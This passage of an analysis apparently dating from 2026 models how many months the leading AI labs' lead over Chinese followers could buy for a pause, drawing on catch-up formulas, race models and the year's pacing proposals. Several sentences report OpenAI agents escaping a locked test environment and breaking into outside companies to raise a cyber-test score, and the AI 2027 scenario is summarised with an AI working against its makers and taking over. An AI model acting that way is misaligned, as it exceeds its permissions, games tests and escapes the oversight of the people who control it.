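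If the leaders return to their normal pace once the followers catch up, the frontier stays behind its old schedule by the amount in the last column. If the leaders stay paused, the followers set the frontier from then on, and any further delay depends on how fast they can advance without a lab ahead of them to learn from.

### How quickly the leaders' help runs out

The 16-month figure is too optimistic because it assumes that followers lose the leaders' help on the day the leaders stop. Followers could keep learning from models already on sale until they matched those models. At the other extreme, if this help continued in full until followers caught up, they would need L months, whatever the value of k.

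An assumption in between is that the help fades as the distance shrinks, since there is less and less left to copy. If g is the remaining distance, the followers' pace is (1 − k) + kg/L, and the time they need to catch a leader that has stopped is

(L / k) × ln(1 / (1 − k))

| Leaders' help after a full stop | L = 4, k = 0.25 | L = 8, k = 0.5 | L = 6, k = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues in full until followers draw level | 4 months | 8 months | 6 months |
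| Fades as the distance shrinks | 4.6 months | 11.1 months | 12.1 months |
| Ends at once | 5.3 months | 16 months | 30 months |

The three assumptions give similar pause lengths if followers do most of their own research, but the lengths differ by a factor of five if followers depend heavily on the leaders.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes fading help in a fuller model of two rival countries. The follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Gan took both numbers from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the 12 months is an input to the model, not a result. In the model, the two numbers imply that 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader.

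With a lag of six months and a share of 81%, the formula for fading help gives 12.4 months. This is close to Gan's result partly by luck. Gan also starts the follower at a slower pace than the leader and lets the follower's own research speed up, and these two differences roughly cancel. The formula for help that ends at once would give 32 months, and k would have to be 0.5 instead of 0.81 for it to give 12. An estimate of k is therefore usable only with the assumption about fading that produced it.

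Fading help also changes the comparison between stopping and slowing down. If the leaders slow down but still move faster than followers can manage alone (s greater than 1 − k), the lead shrinks to a smaller, steady size and the followers never catch up. With L = 8, k = 0.5 and leaders at three-quarters speed, the lead settles at four months of normal progress. Under the basic formula, the followers would draw level after 64 months.

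Gan reaches the same conclusion. A leader that advances more slowly than the follower can through its own research will lose its lead unless it reaches the final milestone first. A leader that slows down less can stay in front, but its lead shrinks, which leaves less time for a full stop later. If followers depend on the leaders, a mild slowdown could last for years, while a full stop would last about a year.

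### Unreleased models, safety margins and faster followers

The leaders may be able to stop at the level of their best internal model, which would add their unreleased lead, H, to the distance followers must cover. In two recent cases this lead was three and a half to four months, before subtracting the followers' delays. The lead counts only while the model stays inside the company, because followers can start learning from the model once it is on sale.

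Leaders would also want to restart before anyone caught up, because they need time to notice a follower's progress and resume work. If this safety margin is R, followers can cover a distance of L + H − R during the pause. With a lag of four months, an unreleased lead of three months and a margin of two months, that distance is five months.

The followers' own research may also speed up or slow down during a pause. If their own research runs at a times its normal pace, it contributes (1 − k)a, and the distance shrinks by (1 − k)(a − s) every month:

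time to catch up = (L + H − R) / ((1 − k)(a − s))

If a is no greater than s, the followers never catch up. Otherwise the postponement is 1 − s times this result, which depends on s unless a is 1. When restraint makes followers faster, a short full stop postpones the frontier by more than a long slowdown does. Suppose the distance is four months, k is 0 and the followers' research speeds up by half (a = 1.5). A full stop (s = 0) then lasts 2.7 months and postpones the frontier by the same amount. Half speed (s = 0.5) lasts four months but postpones the frontier by only two.

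The baseline case is a full stop with a lag of five months, an unreleased lead of two months, a margin of two months, k = 0.3 and a = 1. In this case, followers catch up to within the margin after 7.1 months. The table shows which input matters most by changing one at a time. The ranges for L and H roughly follow the measurements, while those for R, k and a are guesses.

| Input | Low value | Length of pause | High value | Length of pause |
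|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag (L) | 2 months | 2.9 months | 10 months | 14.3 months |
| Unreleased lead (H) | 0 | 4.3 months | 3.5 months | 9.3 months |
| Safety margin (R) | 0 | 10 months | 4 months | 4.3 months |
| Share from leaders (k) | 0 | 5 months | 0.8 | 25 months |
| Followers' own pace (a) | 0.5 | 14.3 months | 2 | 3.6 months |

The share k has by far the largest effect on the length of the pause, but only if the leaders' help ends at once. If that help fades gradually, k = 0.8 gives a pause of ten months instead of 25, and the lag and the followers' own pace matter most. Benchmarks can put bounds on the lag, but nobody has measured how followers' research would respond to a pause, and that response could easily halve or double the estimate.

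### When the catch-up time is random

An average lag of four months doesn't mean that a follower will arrive in month four. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, treats the time until someone acquires a substitute for a withheld model as random. The substitute might come from independent development, theft, distillation or another company's release. The chance of getting one is the same at every moment, so the probability of having one by time t is

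1 − e^(−λt)

where the average wait is 1/λ. If the average is four months, there is a 22% chance that the substitute arrives within the first month and a 14% chance that it still hasn't after eight. A pause planned to last exactly four months would end too late 63% of the time. Keeping that risk down to 20% would mean resuming after 27 days.

These odds are probably too pessimistic for a developer that has to train its own model. Training takes time, so a developer that has just started is very unlikely to finish in the first month. The assumption of a constant chance fits theft or a leak better.

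The time until the first follower catches up also depends on the number of followers. Commey adds the rates when one actor has several independent routes to a substitute, and the same rule applies to several developers. If three developers each need 12 months on average, the first arrives after an average of four months. Independence is a strong assumption, since new export controls would slow all the Chinese developers and one published method could help them all.

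Commey's main result is that restriction delays only those who lack substitutes, so a state that already has an equivalent model loses nothing when another developer withholds one. In the paper's illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers acquire substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year and ordinary defenders at 0.70, which gives them a 61% and a 50% chance, respectively, of having one after a year. Releasing the model at that point would therefore help the excluded defenders more often than the sophisticated attackers. Casual attackers with no other source would gain the most, because restriction had kept the whole capability from them.

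The ordering can reverse. If attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, releasing the model after a year adds 3.7 times as much capability to the attackers. Commey doesn't conclude that release is generally better. In the paper's calculations, the best policy depends heavily on the range of values the analyst allows.

Giving defenders early access helps only if they finish deploying their protections before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at rate μ and the early-access period lasts τ, the probability is

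μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Suppose defenders need 4.8 months on average, as in Commey's baseline, and attackers need four to find a substitute. In a four-month period, defenders finish first 38% of the time. Extending the period indefinitely raises this only to 45%, because attackers often finish first. Cutting the defenders' average to two months would help more, raising their chance of finishing first within four months to 63%.

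The model covers a laboratory that has already built something and must decide who gets it. It assumes that each actor either has an adequate substitute or doesn't, and that no actor speeds up or slows down in response when the leaders slow down. It therefore can't be used to calculate how long a pause in development could last, but it does show why an average lag is a poor deadline.

### Why automated research changes the meaning of a lag

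If AI systems take over much of AI research, the leaders' progress may speed up sharply. A six-month lag would then mean a much larger gap in capability than it does now.

Gan's scenario starts with a model that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. For the same computing power, research is ten times as fast at the end as at the start. Computing power also doubles every six months. At full speed, the whole period takes 18 months, and progress through the second half of the capability scale happens in the last three months.

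The scale in the table runs from 0 to 100, and the values are calculated from Gan's equations. In every row, the trailing developer is exactly six months behind.

| Months since the start | Leader | Six months behind | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.9 | 0 | 9.9 |
| 12 | 29.4 | 9.9 | 19.5 |
| 15 | 49.3 | 17.8 | 31.5 |
| 18 | 100 | 29.4 | 70.6 |

The lag stays the same while the gap grows sevenfold. How long the trailing developer would need to close the gap depends on whether its research speeds up too. If it can follow the leader's path, it would need six months. If it only managed the leader's average pace from the first six months, it would need about 43 months. A measured lag of six months is consistent with both cases.

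A safety margin measured in months has the same problem. In this scenario, the leader gains 1.3 points in the first month and 25, a quarter of the scale, in the last. A government that takes a month to notice that a rival has resumed work would therefore miss much more progress late in the scenario than early on, so the margin R would have to grow as research speeds up.

Gan assumes that three-quarters of the danger lies in the second half of the scale. On that assumption, leaders who waited for a large gap before pausing would already have run much of the risk they wanted to avoid.

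Gan calls the calibration illustrative, and the tenfold increase in research speed is an assumption, so none of these numbers is a forecast. The general point depends only on progress accelerating, as it already has on the benchmark indices.

### Resuming with more chips

Leaders that stop training stronger models may still receive chips they have already ordered. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that very large data centres typically take several years to build. Meta's Hyperion site has a lead time of four to five years, and a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years. Most projects started at the beginning of a pause of four to 16 months would therefore still be unfinished when it ended, but sites started earlier would keep opening during the pause.

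The leaders would then resume with more computing power than they had when they stopped. According to *Cruxes for overhang*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the progress of a laboratory in this position would fall somewhere between continuing at its old rate and jumping to where it would have been without the pause.

Gan's equations give one possible intermediate case. In them, research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so it doubles in a year for an AI of the same capability. If a leader pauses for 12 months at the start of the scenario and then devotes the usual share of its chips to capability research, it takes 11.2 months after the pause, instead of 18, to reach the final milestone. It gets there 5.2 months later than it would have without pausing, so more than half of the 12-month delay has disappeared.

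The leader doesn't have to use its chips that way. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows that a lab starting a year late can follow the original schedule, one year behind, with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It could spend the other three-eighths on safety research or customers and still keep the full 12 months of postponement. An agreement that limits the length of a pause but not the pace afterwards could lose much of what the pause gained.

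Evidence from other technologies on whether progress catches up after a pause is mixed. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* looks at the land speed record, among other cases. Progress stopped in 1939, and significant gains did not resume until 1963. Two years of very rapid progress followed, helped by more powerful engines, but the record did not quite return to its earlier trend. An earlier pause in the same record produced no catch-up. The US navy's total tonnage also seems to have rebounded after the interwar limits, and perhaps the Italian navy's did too, but the tonnage of the other great powers' navies did not.

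Accumulated chips may also let leaders regain a lead they have lost. Suppose a follower catches up but has only a sixth of the leader's computing power. Under the square-root rule, its own research would run at about 41% of the leader's pace. If the leader resumes its normal pace and the follower learns nothing from it, the lead grows by 0.59 months per month and reaches four months after just under seven months. It would take longer if the follower started copying again.

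Leaders who were confident of this could set the safety margin R below zero and let followers pass them for a while. They would stay paused longer, but developers outside the agreement would then be the first to go beyond the level where the leaders thought it wise to stop.

The trailing country also accumulates chips during a pause. Gan considers a pause that both countries join, in which the trailing one might secretly resume development. Its distance from the frozen frontier stays the same, but its growing computing power cuts the time it would need to catch up from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months after two years. If it had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months, even at the start.

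A shorter catch-up time requires faster and more expensive monitoring. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 32, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. These dates depend on assumed values for each country's interests, but the time members have to respond shrinks every month under any agreement that freezes capability but lets chips accumulate.

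### How rivals respond to a shrinking lead

So far the followers' pace has been an input to the calculation. Game theory instead models what developers would choose to do, given what they expect from their rivals.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, and that team's safety level is the probability that the AI doesn't cause a disaster. A team gets 1 if it builds the AI without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds the AI without a disaster. The enmity e runs from 0, for a team that doesn't mind who wins, to 1, for a team that thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

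Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety S, the second team can win only by choosing a safety level below S − Δ, so its expected payoff from winning is at most S − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect S(1 − e). The two are equal when

S = Δ / e

This is the highest level of safety that the leader can sustain. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, that level is only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With enmity of 0.25, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.8. In the accounting above, leaders can give up at most their lead, but here they can give up more if the rival would rather see them succeed than take a greater risk itself.

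When capabilities are public, adding teams makes the race more dangerous because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. With full enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. If no team knew any team's capability, including its own, the chances would be 50% and 80%. Precise public measurements of the lag could therefore make leaders less cautious in a close race.

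The model doesn't include time. The teams choose once, they don't learn from one another, and a leader can't stop and resume. The model explains why a larger lead permits more caution, but it can't be used to calculate how many months of pause a lead allows.

The model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) also includes time. Two states learn about a technology in three steps, with a fixed chance in each period of reaching the next step. They can deploy the most powerful version they know how to build, deploy a weaker version that they understand better, or wait. At the third step, the technology is completely safe.

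A state that is far behind gives up, because even a reckless attempt is unlikely to win. As it catches up, cutting corners on safety starts to give it a real chance of winning. If enmity is high, it will take that chance, and the leader may take more risks in response. Once the two are level, the former laggard becomes more careful because it can achieve the same performance more safely. If enmity is only moderate, the laggard doesn't cut corners until it has caught up, so the race is more dangerous when the two are level.

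During a pause, followers move through these stages. If they are hostile, the period just before they catch up could be the most dangerous, which is a reason for a safety margin longer than the time needed to restart. If they are less hostile, the danger comes later.

The same model shows how safety research done during a pause could backfire. In one example with low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Above about 20%, neither deploys it. Reducing the risk per attempt from 22% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would then deploy. Larger safety improvements do reduce the total risk.

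Stafford and colleagues assume that knowledge grows at a fixed pace for both sides. In their model, states can delay deployment but not research, so it doesn't directly represent a pause in development. When there are several possible outcomes, they examine only the least dangerous one, and real rivals might do worse.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can change their speed of development at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible when the leading firm gets ahead of it. In one strategy, the leader races to a chosen distance beyond the safe level, then pauses until either safety knowledge or the follower catches up. The follower keeps racing until it catches up with the leader, and then the two can slow down together.

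Whether this works depends on the level of risk. When risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, pacing is a stable strategy for both firms, but racing regardless of the other's position is not. At intermediate levels, either strategy can be stable. In one intermediate example, a leader whose rival will always race gets a payoff of 0.345 from racing throughout and 0.340 from slowing down until the rival catches up. The leader would do better to slow down if it expected the rival to reciprocate. Firms could therefore want the same pause and still fail to start it because each expects the other to race.

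*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In the race it models, competitors deploy early however large the shared catastrophe would be, because the fear of coming second removes the value of waiting. The winner of that race gains a sizeable advantage. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model earn profits throughout and can respond to each other's changes of speed, which gives them more ways to cooperate.

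A firm can respond to a rival's stop only if it knows about it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can never restart once they stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and the risk eventually outweighs the profit from continuing, both stop after a limited time. If they find out too slowly, they may race until disaster, because neither expects the other to respond in time if it stops. But faster detection also reduces what each firm loses by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, and when trust is moderate, this can prevent either from stopping first.

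The unreleased lead H adds to the distance that followers must cover, but it also keeps members of the agreement from seeing what the others are doing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh show that longer delays between building and deploying a model can make pacing impossible to sustain at intermediate levels of risk. If models stay hidden for 105 days and the agreed pace is half speed, a company that secretly races gains 52 days' worth of full-speed progress before anyone can tell. Outside evaluators with access to internal models could detect this sooner.

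## Forecasts, scenarios and expert judgement about spending the lead

Company leaders, forecasters and policy researchers mostly agree that Chinese developers are some months behind the American leaders, but they disagree about what to do with that time. Some want the leading labs to spend the lead on safety. Others think the lead is too short for that, either because China would use a slowdown to overtake the United States or because making AI safe will take years.

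### Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months

Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper, *2028*, describes American models as "at least several months" ahead. It argues that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they tightened export controls and stopped Chinese developers from distilling American models.

Anthropic expects a longer lead to make caution easier, because when developers in two countries are nearly tied, companies feel pressure to release models without enough testing and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. The military argument for a lead is that if a Chinese lab had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government would have had first use of its hacking capabilities. Anthropic thinks talks with China on safety would go best if the United States were far ahead.

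The paper cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much computing as China's AI sector. If training runs differ by the same factor and computing grows at the recent rate on both sides, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a formula that implies a lag of about nine months for followers that have the leaders' current methods. A 12-month lag would also require followers' methods to be about six months out of date, and a 24-month lag would require them to be more than two years out of date. DeepSeek needed only 4.3 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model. The lower end of Anthropic's range looks achievable if the leaders can keep their methods secret a little longer than that, but the upper end looks very ambitious.

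### Amodei's limit on slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up AI research noticeably since the summer, and OpenAI had lost control of some of its own agents. Axios reported that these agents had escaped a locked test environment in July and broken into at least two outside companies to get a higher score on a cyber test. Amodei feared that a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

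By pacing, Amodei means giving companies enough time to make each model safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it. Training would continue. The plan has three steps, which need not come in strict order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
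3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China.

In the essay, Amodei dismisses the pause proposals of 2023 because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangerous ones to come. He thinks current models are worth studying, and that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

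According to a passage quoted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), pacing by the democracies alone "will be limited by the lead that U.S. companies have", because Chinese projects would pull ahead if the companies slowed by more than that. The passage gives no figure for the lead, but Anthropic's estimate from May is well short of a year or two. Under the simple pause formula, a four-month lead postpones the frontier by 12 months only if followers get two-thirds of their progress from the leaders and lose all of that share as soon as the leaders stop. The extra year or two therefore depends on first lengthening the lead, as Anthropic proposed in May, or on the third step.

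If Amodei's forecast is right and American labs could build the dangerous agents six to 12 months after the essay, Chinese developers who stay three to eight months behind could build them nine to 20 months after it. A slowdown by the American labs would change that only to the extent that it also slowed the Chinese developers.

### Greenblatt's plans

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI under control, sorts strategies by the time available for safety work. That time depends mainly on who is willing to act.

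| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through a strong international agreement | About ten years |
| B | The US government, which makes a longer lead a top priority | One to three years |
| C | The leading company, with little government help | Two to nine months |
| D | A few concerned staff at a company that won't spend its lead | Very little |

Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months falls under Plan B because only a government can tighten export controls. Most measured lags between American and Chinese developers fall within Plan C's range of two to nine months. But Greenblatt counts the lead over any company that is less willing to spend time on safety, and the nearest such company may be American. Anthropic took 47 days to match OpenAI's record of April 2026, so either company acting alone would have had less time than Plan C assumes. Plan C's range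 is realistic only if the American leaders slow down together.

### The slowdown in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, tells the story of a fictional American company that automates its own research. In mid-2026 the leading Chinese developer is about six months behind. China steals the American company's model weights in early 2027, and by the autumn the lag is two months. A committee then learns that the company's newest AI may be working against its makers, and the story splits into two endings.

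In one ending of the story, the leading company carries on, partly because China is so close, and AI eventually takes over. In the other, the company goes back to an older model that its researchers can check. A two-month lead would hardly be long enough for that, so the company relies mostly on computing power that the US government transfers to it from rival American companies. The transfer raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. If research speed grows with the square root of computing power, as in Gan's model, this makes the company's research about 1.6 times as fast.

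The scenario's assumed lag for mid-2026 was a good forecast, since the best open-weight Chinese models released that summer were four to seven months behind the leading models on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This supports the scenario's starting point, but it isn't evidence for the theft, the committee's choice or either ending.

### A lead measured in chips

Parrack (2026), writing for the research organisation Forethought, argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that people should count the American lead in computing rather than the lead in research. Parrack accepts that the research lead is only a few months, but the computing lead is about nine to one and would take years to close. Leaders that kept this advantage could let followers come closer and still pull away later.

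The argument depends on how research speed varies with computing power. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. This nearly matches the square-root rule, under which research speed grows with the square root of computing power.

If China devoted half its computing to research, the United States could match that with about 6% of its own and would have 17 times as much left over as China for running AI in the economy and the armed forces. If the United States used twice as much computing for research as China, it would need about 11% of its total, and under the square-root rule its research would be 1.4 times as fast as China's.

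Parrack also doubts that pacing would slow a company much. OpenAI has had to pause work after its agents misbehaved, and it cancelled the release of a model in September. It has notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. Parrack estimates that such setbacks delayed at least one company by weeks to months, and suggests that a steadier pace could match or beat a sprint. OpenAI was still among the leaders on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in October, so its pauses did not obviously ruin its position, though nobody knows where it would have ranked without them.

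Parrack raises one difficulty with relying on chips, which is that a research lead is worth little if China can steal the weights or copy the methods overnight. Labs would therefore have to use some of the time gained to improve their security, and Parrack, citing RAND, says they are not on track to withstand a state attacker.

The other difficulty is that Parrack asks whether the United States can stay ahead of China. More computing power would help it do that, and would let it run several defensive AI systems for every Chinese attacker. But it wouldn't stop a follower from reaching the level at which the leaders had slowed down and then losing control of its own model. The lag in months still matters to anyone who fears that outcome most.

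### The argument that China would not wait

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, argued on 12 September that slowing down lets adversaries without safety qualms catch up. Berkowitz observed that nobody in China seemed to have had the same change of heart as the American executives. Leavy (2026) took a similar view in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. President Trump showed no interest in slowing down.

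The measurements support this argument. By Raschka's count, Moonshot is only about three months behind, so an American slowdown of even half a year could erase the lead.

Sacks also suspected the companies' motives. If OpenAI and Anthropic did not slow down voluntarily, he would take it as proof that they were seeking regulation to protect themselves from competitors, or trying to influence the elections.

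The argument assumes that the lead would keep protecting the United States if nobody slowed down. A country that stays four months ahead reaches each dangerous level of capability first and has to deal with it first. Whether that is safer than arriving second depends on how likely the leader is to lose control of its models, which the lag does not measure.

### The argument that only an agreement with China is enough

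The AI Futures Project also thinks the lead is too short, but draws the opposite conclusion. Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long". The group doesn't believe that researchers are a year or two away from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe, even with AI's help.

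Lifland therefore recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the American labs should resume, but as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States tried to slow China by other means. Under this plan, the lead has to last only as long as the negotiations, and the labs would use it for safety work only if the negotiations failed.

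*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), shows what a long agreement might require. Lifland lists it among the possible deals. The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of what DeepSeek used for V3. It would also require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a group small enough to escape monitoring could not exceed the limit quickly.

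A fixed limit on computing would weaken as methods improved. At a sixfold improvement per year, 10²⁴ operations would achieve in two years what takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ today. MIRI's draft therefore restricts some research as well. It avoids the problem of the lag by leaving no developers outside the agreement, but its success depends on whether the United States and China would sign and whether they could detect hidden chips and forbidden research.

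In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not sign anything that leaves it permanently in second place. A joint freeze at today's levels would do that, since the American lead would last as long as the freeze. Salib thinks the United States must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal. Anthropic believes China would negotiate best from far behind, which is compatible with Salib's argument only if the United States would eventually give up part of its lead. It could do so by agreeing to a common ceiling on capability, since Chinese developers could keep working until they reached it.

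### Whether Chinese developers would slow down too

Leicht and Singer (2026) report in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that China's foreign ministry first responded to the September proposals by describing Amodei's call for pacing as "fearmongering". They attribute the reaction partly to China's fierce opposition to any American attempt to contain its economy.

Amodei had given China grounds for that reading. In the same essay, he asked the industry to slow down and asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres. China's commerce ministry responded to these demands, and *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes an official reply that treated the slowdown and the restrictions as one plan. To Beijing, a voluntary slowdown by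 American companies combined with American limits on Chinese companies looks like an easier way for the United States to keep its lead.

Some evidence suggests that China's government is not racing for superintelligence in particular. Anthropic says the government's AI+ Initiative gives high priority to using AI in the economy and the state, and that growing numbers of Chinese researchers worry about safety. A government that mainly wants useful AI in factories and offices has less to lose from a limit on the most advanced models. Singer thinks Beijing's position could change once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

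Anthropic is less hopeful about China's aims. It cites the tens of billions of dollars Beijing has spent on AI and chips, and reports that only three of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of last year. Both readings could be right, since a government can care most about applications while its companies compete to have the best model. Unless the government restrains them, the companies' behaviour matters most for a pause, and in 2026 the companies showed little restraint.

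Official statements on human control are weaker evidence than they may seem. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November and, by China's account, agreed to keep it "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this. A developer could honour both commitments and still train a more capable model every two months.

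### From the July statement to the White House accord

The employees' statement "Pacing the Frontier" came out on 28 July. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for tools to use "if it ever becomes necessary". The statement left open when to slow down and for how long. By mid-September nearly 1,400 people had signed it.

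Amodei's essay appeared on 12 September, and the heads of three rival companies backed it within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose SpaceX owns xAI, wrote that "Dario is right", and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the companies needed to pace frontier development. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Berkowitz noted that the companies still had to agree on what "slow" meant.

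Leicht and Singer write that the companies in such an agreement would have to choose a standard, which could be a level of capability, the share of computing they use for research, or the balance between running current models and building new ones. Someone would have to check compliance. The government would have to remove legal obstacles and bind companies that refuse to join, because one major developer outside the agreement would leave almost as much risk as before.

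A joint slowdown met a legal obstacle within a week. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that their leaders' support for slowing down was an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. A company that slows down alone avoids this problem, but it can then use only its short lead over its American rivals.

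The White House instead chose a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which six AI companies signed with Trump on 29 September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord could still help a later slowdown, because audits make it easier to check what companies are doing.

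American policy towards China was less settled. The two governments had set up a hotline for AI incidents around Xi's state visit in September, but The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported days later that Trump did not want to go further. After the Shenzhen meeting in November, Trump said the two countries had agreed that they needed some "joint guardrails". He gave no details, and neither side announced a limit on development or a date for one.

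### The proposals of 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would still stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He proposes legislation that includes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future models. A government agency could extend the period substantially.

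A waiting period delays progress by less than its full length, because researchers keep working with the previous model and lose only the extra speed the new one would have given them. Lifland estimates the delay with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The estimates are medians with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
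|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The first row assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. Even so, its longest delay is less than half of the "extra year" that Amodei wanted in September. That delay would also use up most or all of a three-to-five-month lead if Chinese developers kept up their pace. If the lead is eight to ten months, as the private tests suggest, about half of it would remain.

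In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Amodei's answer to this concern, which is that the United States has other ways to restrain China, including three bills on chips that Amodei supports, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees. If the chip controls work, the lead could grow even as the waiting period uses some of it up.

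Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the company to a driver who is near a cliff in thick fog and slows from 90 km/h to 85. Häggström assumes six more generations of Claude, over which the waiting periods would total 84 days. Lifland is more favourable, calling the delay "non-negligible" and useful as practice. Two to four weeks is a small part of even the shortest estimates of China's lag, so Anthropic risks little by trying the experiment. In Lifland's model, a six-week delay to a pretraining run, with other research continuing, would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

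OpenAI made its own proposal on the same day. Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

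perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A model that gives every correct token a 25% chance has a perplexity of 4, and a better model has a lower perplexity.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He shared the company's own figures and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity is easy to game and doesn't measure much of what makes models capable. A limit based on perplexity would also push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which can improve a model's abilities without improving its predictions. A follower could therefore pass the leaders in dangerous skills while all of them stayed within the same limit.

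| Proposal | How long restraint would last | If outsiders catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing the Frontier, July | No duration, since it asks only for the means | No rule |
| Amodei's first essay, September | Aims for an extra year or two | Companies should not slow by more than the US lead |
| White House accord, September | No slowdown | Does not arise |
| Amodei's second essay, November | 60–90 days for each much more capable model, with extensions | Relies on restraining China by other means |
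| OpenAI's limits, November | Until safeguards are adequate for the next level | No rule reported |

Only Amodei's first essay ties the slowdown directly to the lead, and it doesn't specify who would measure that lead or which test they would use. The choice of test could be decisive, because the same Chinese model can be two months behind on one index and eight months behind on another.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

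The deepest disagreement is over how much time safety requires, and better measurements of the lag can't resolve it. Amodei thinks a year or two would help greatly, while Lifland thinks many years are necessary. They differ in their standards as well as their forecasts, because Lifland wants the risk to be very small before anyone builds superintelligence.

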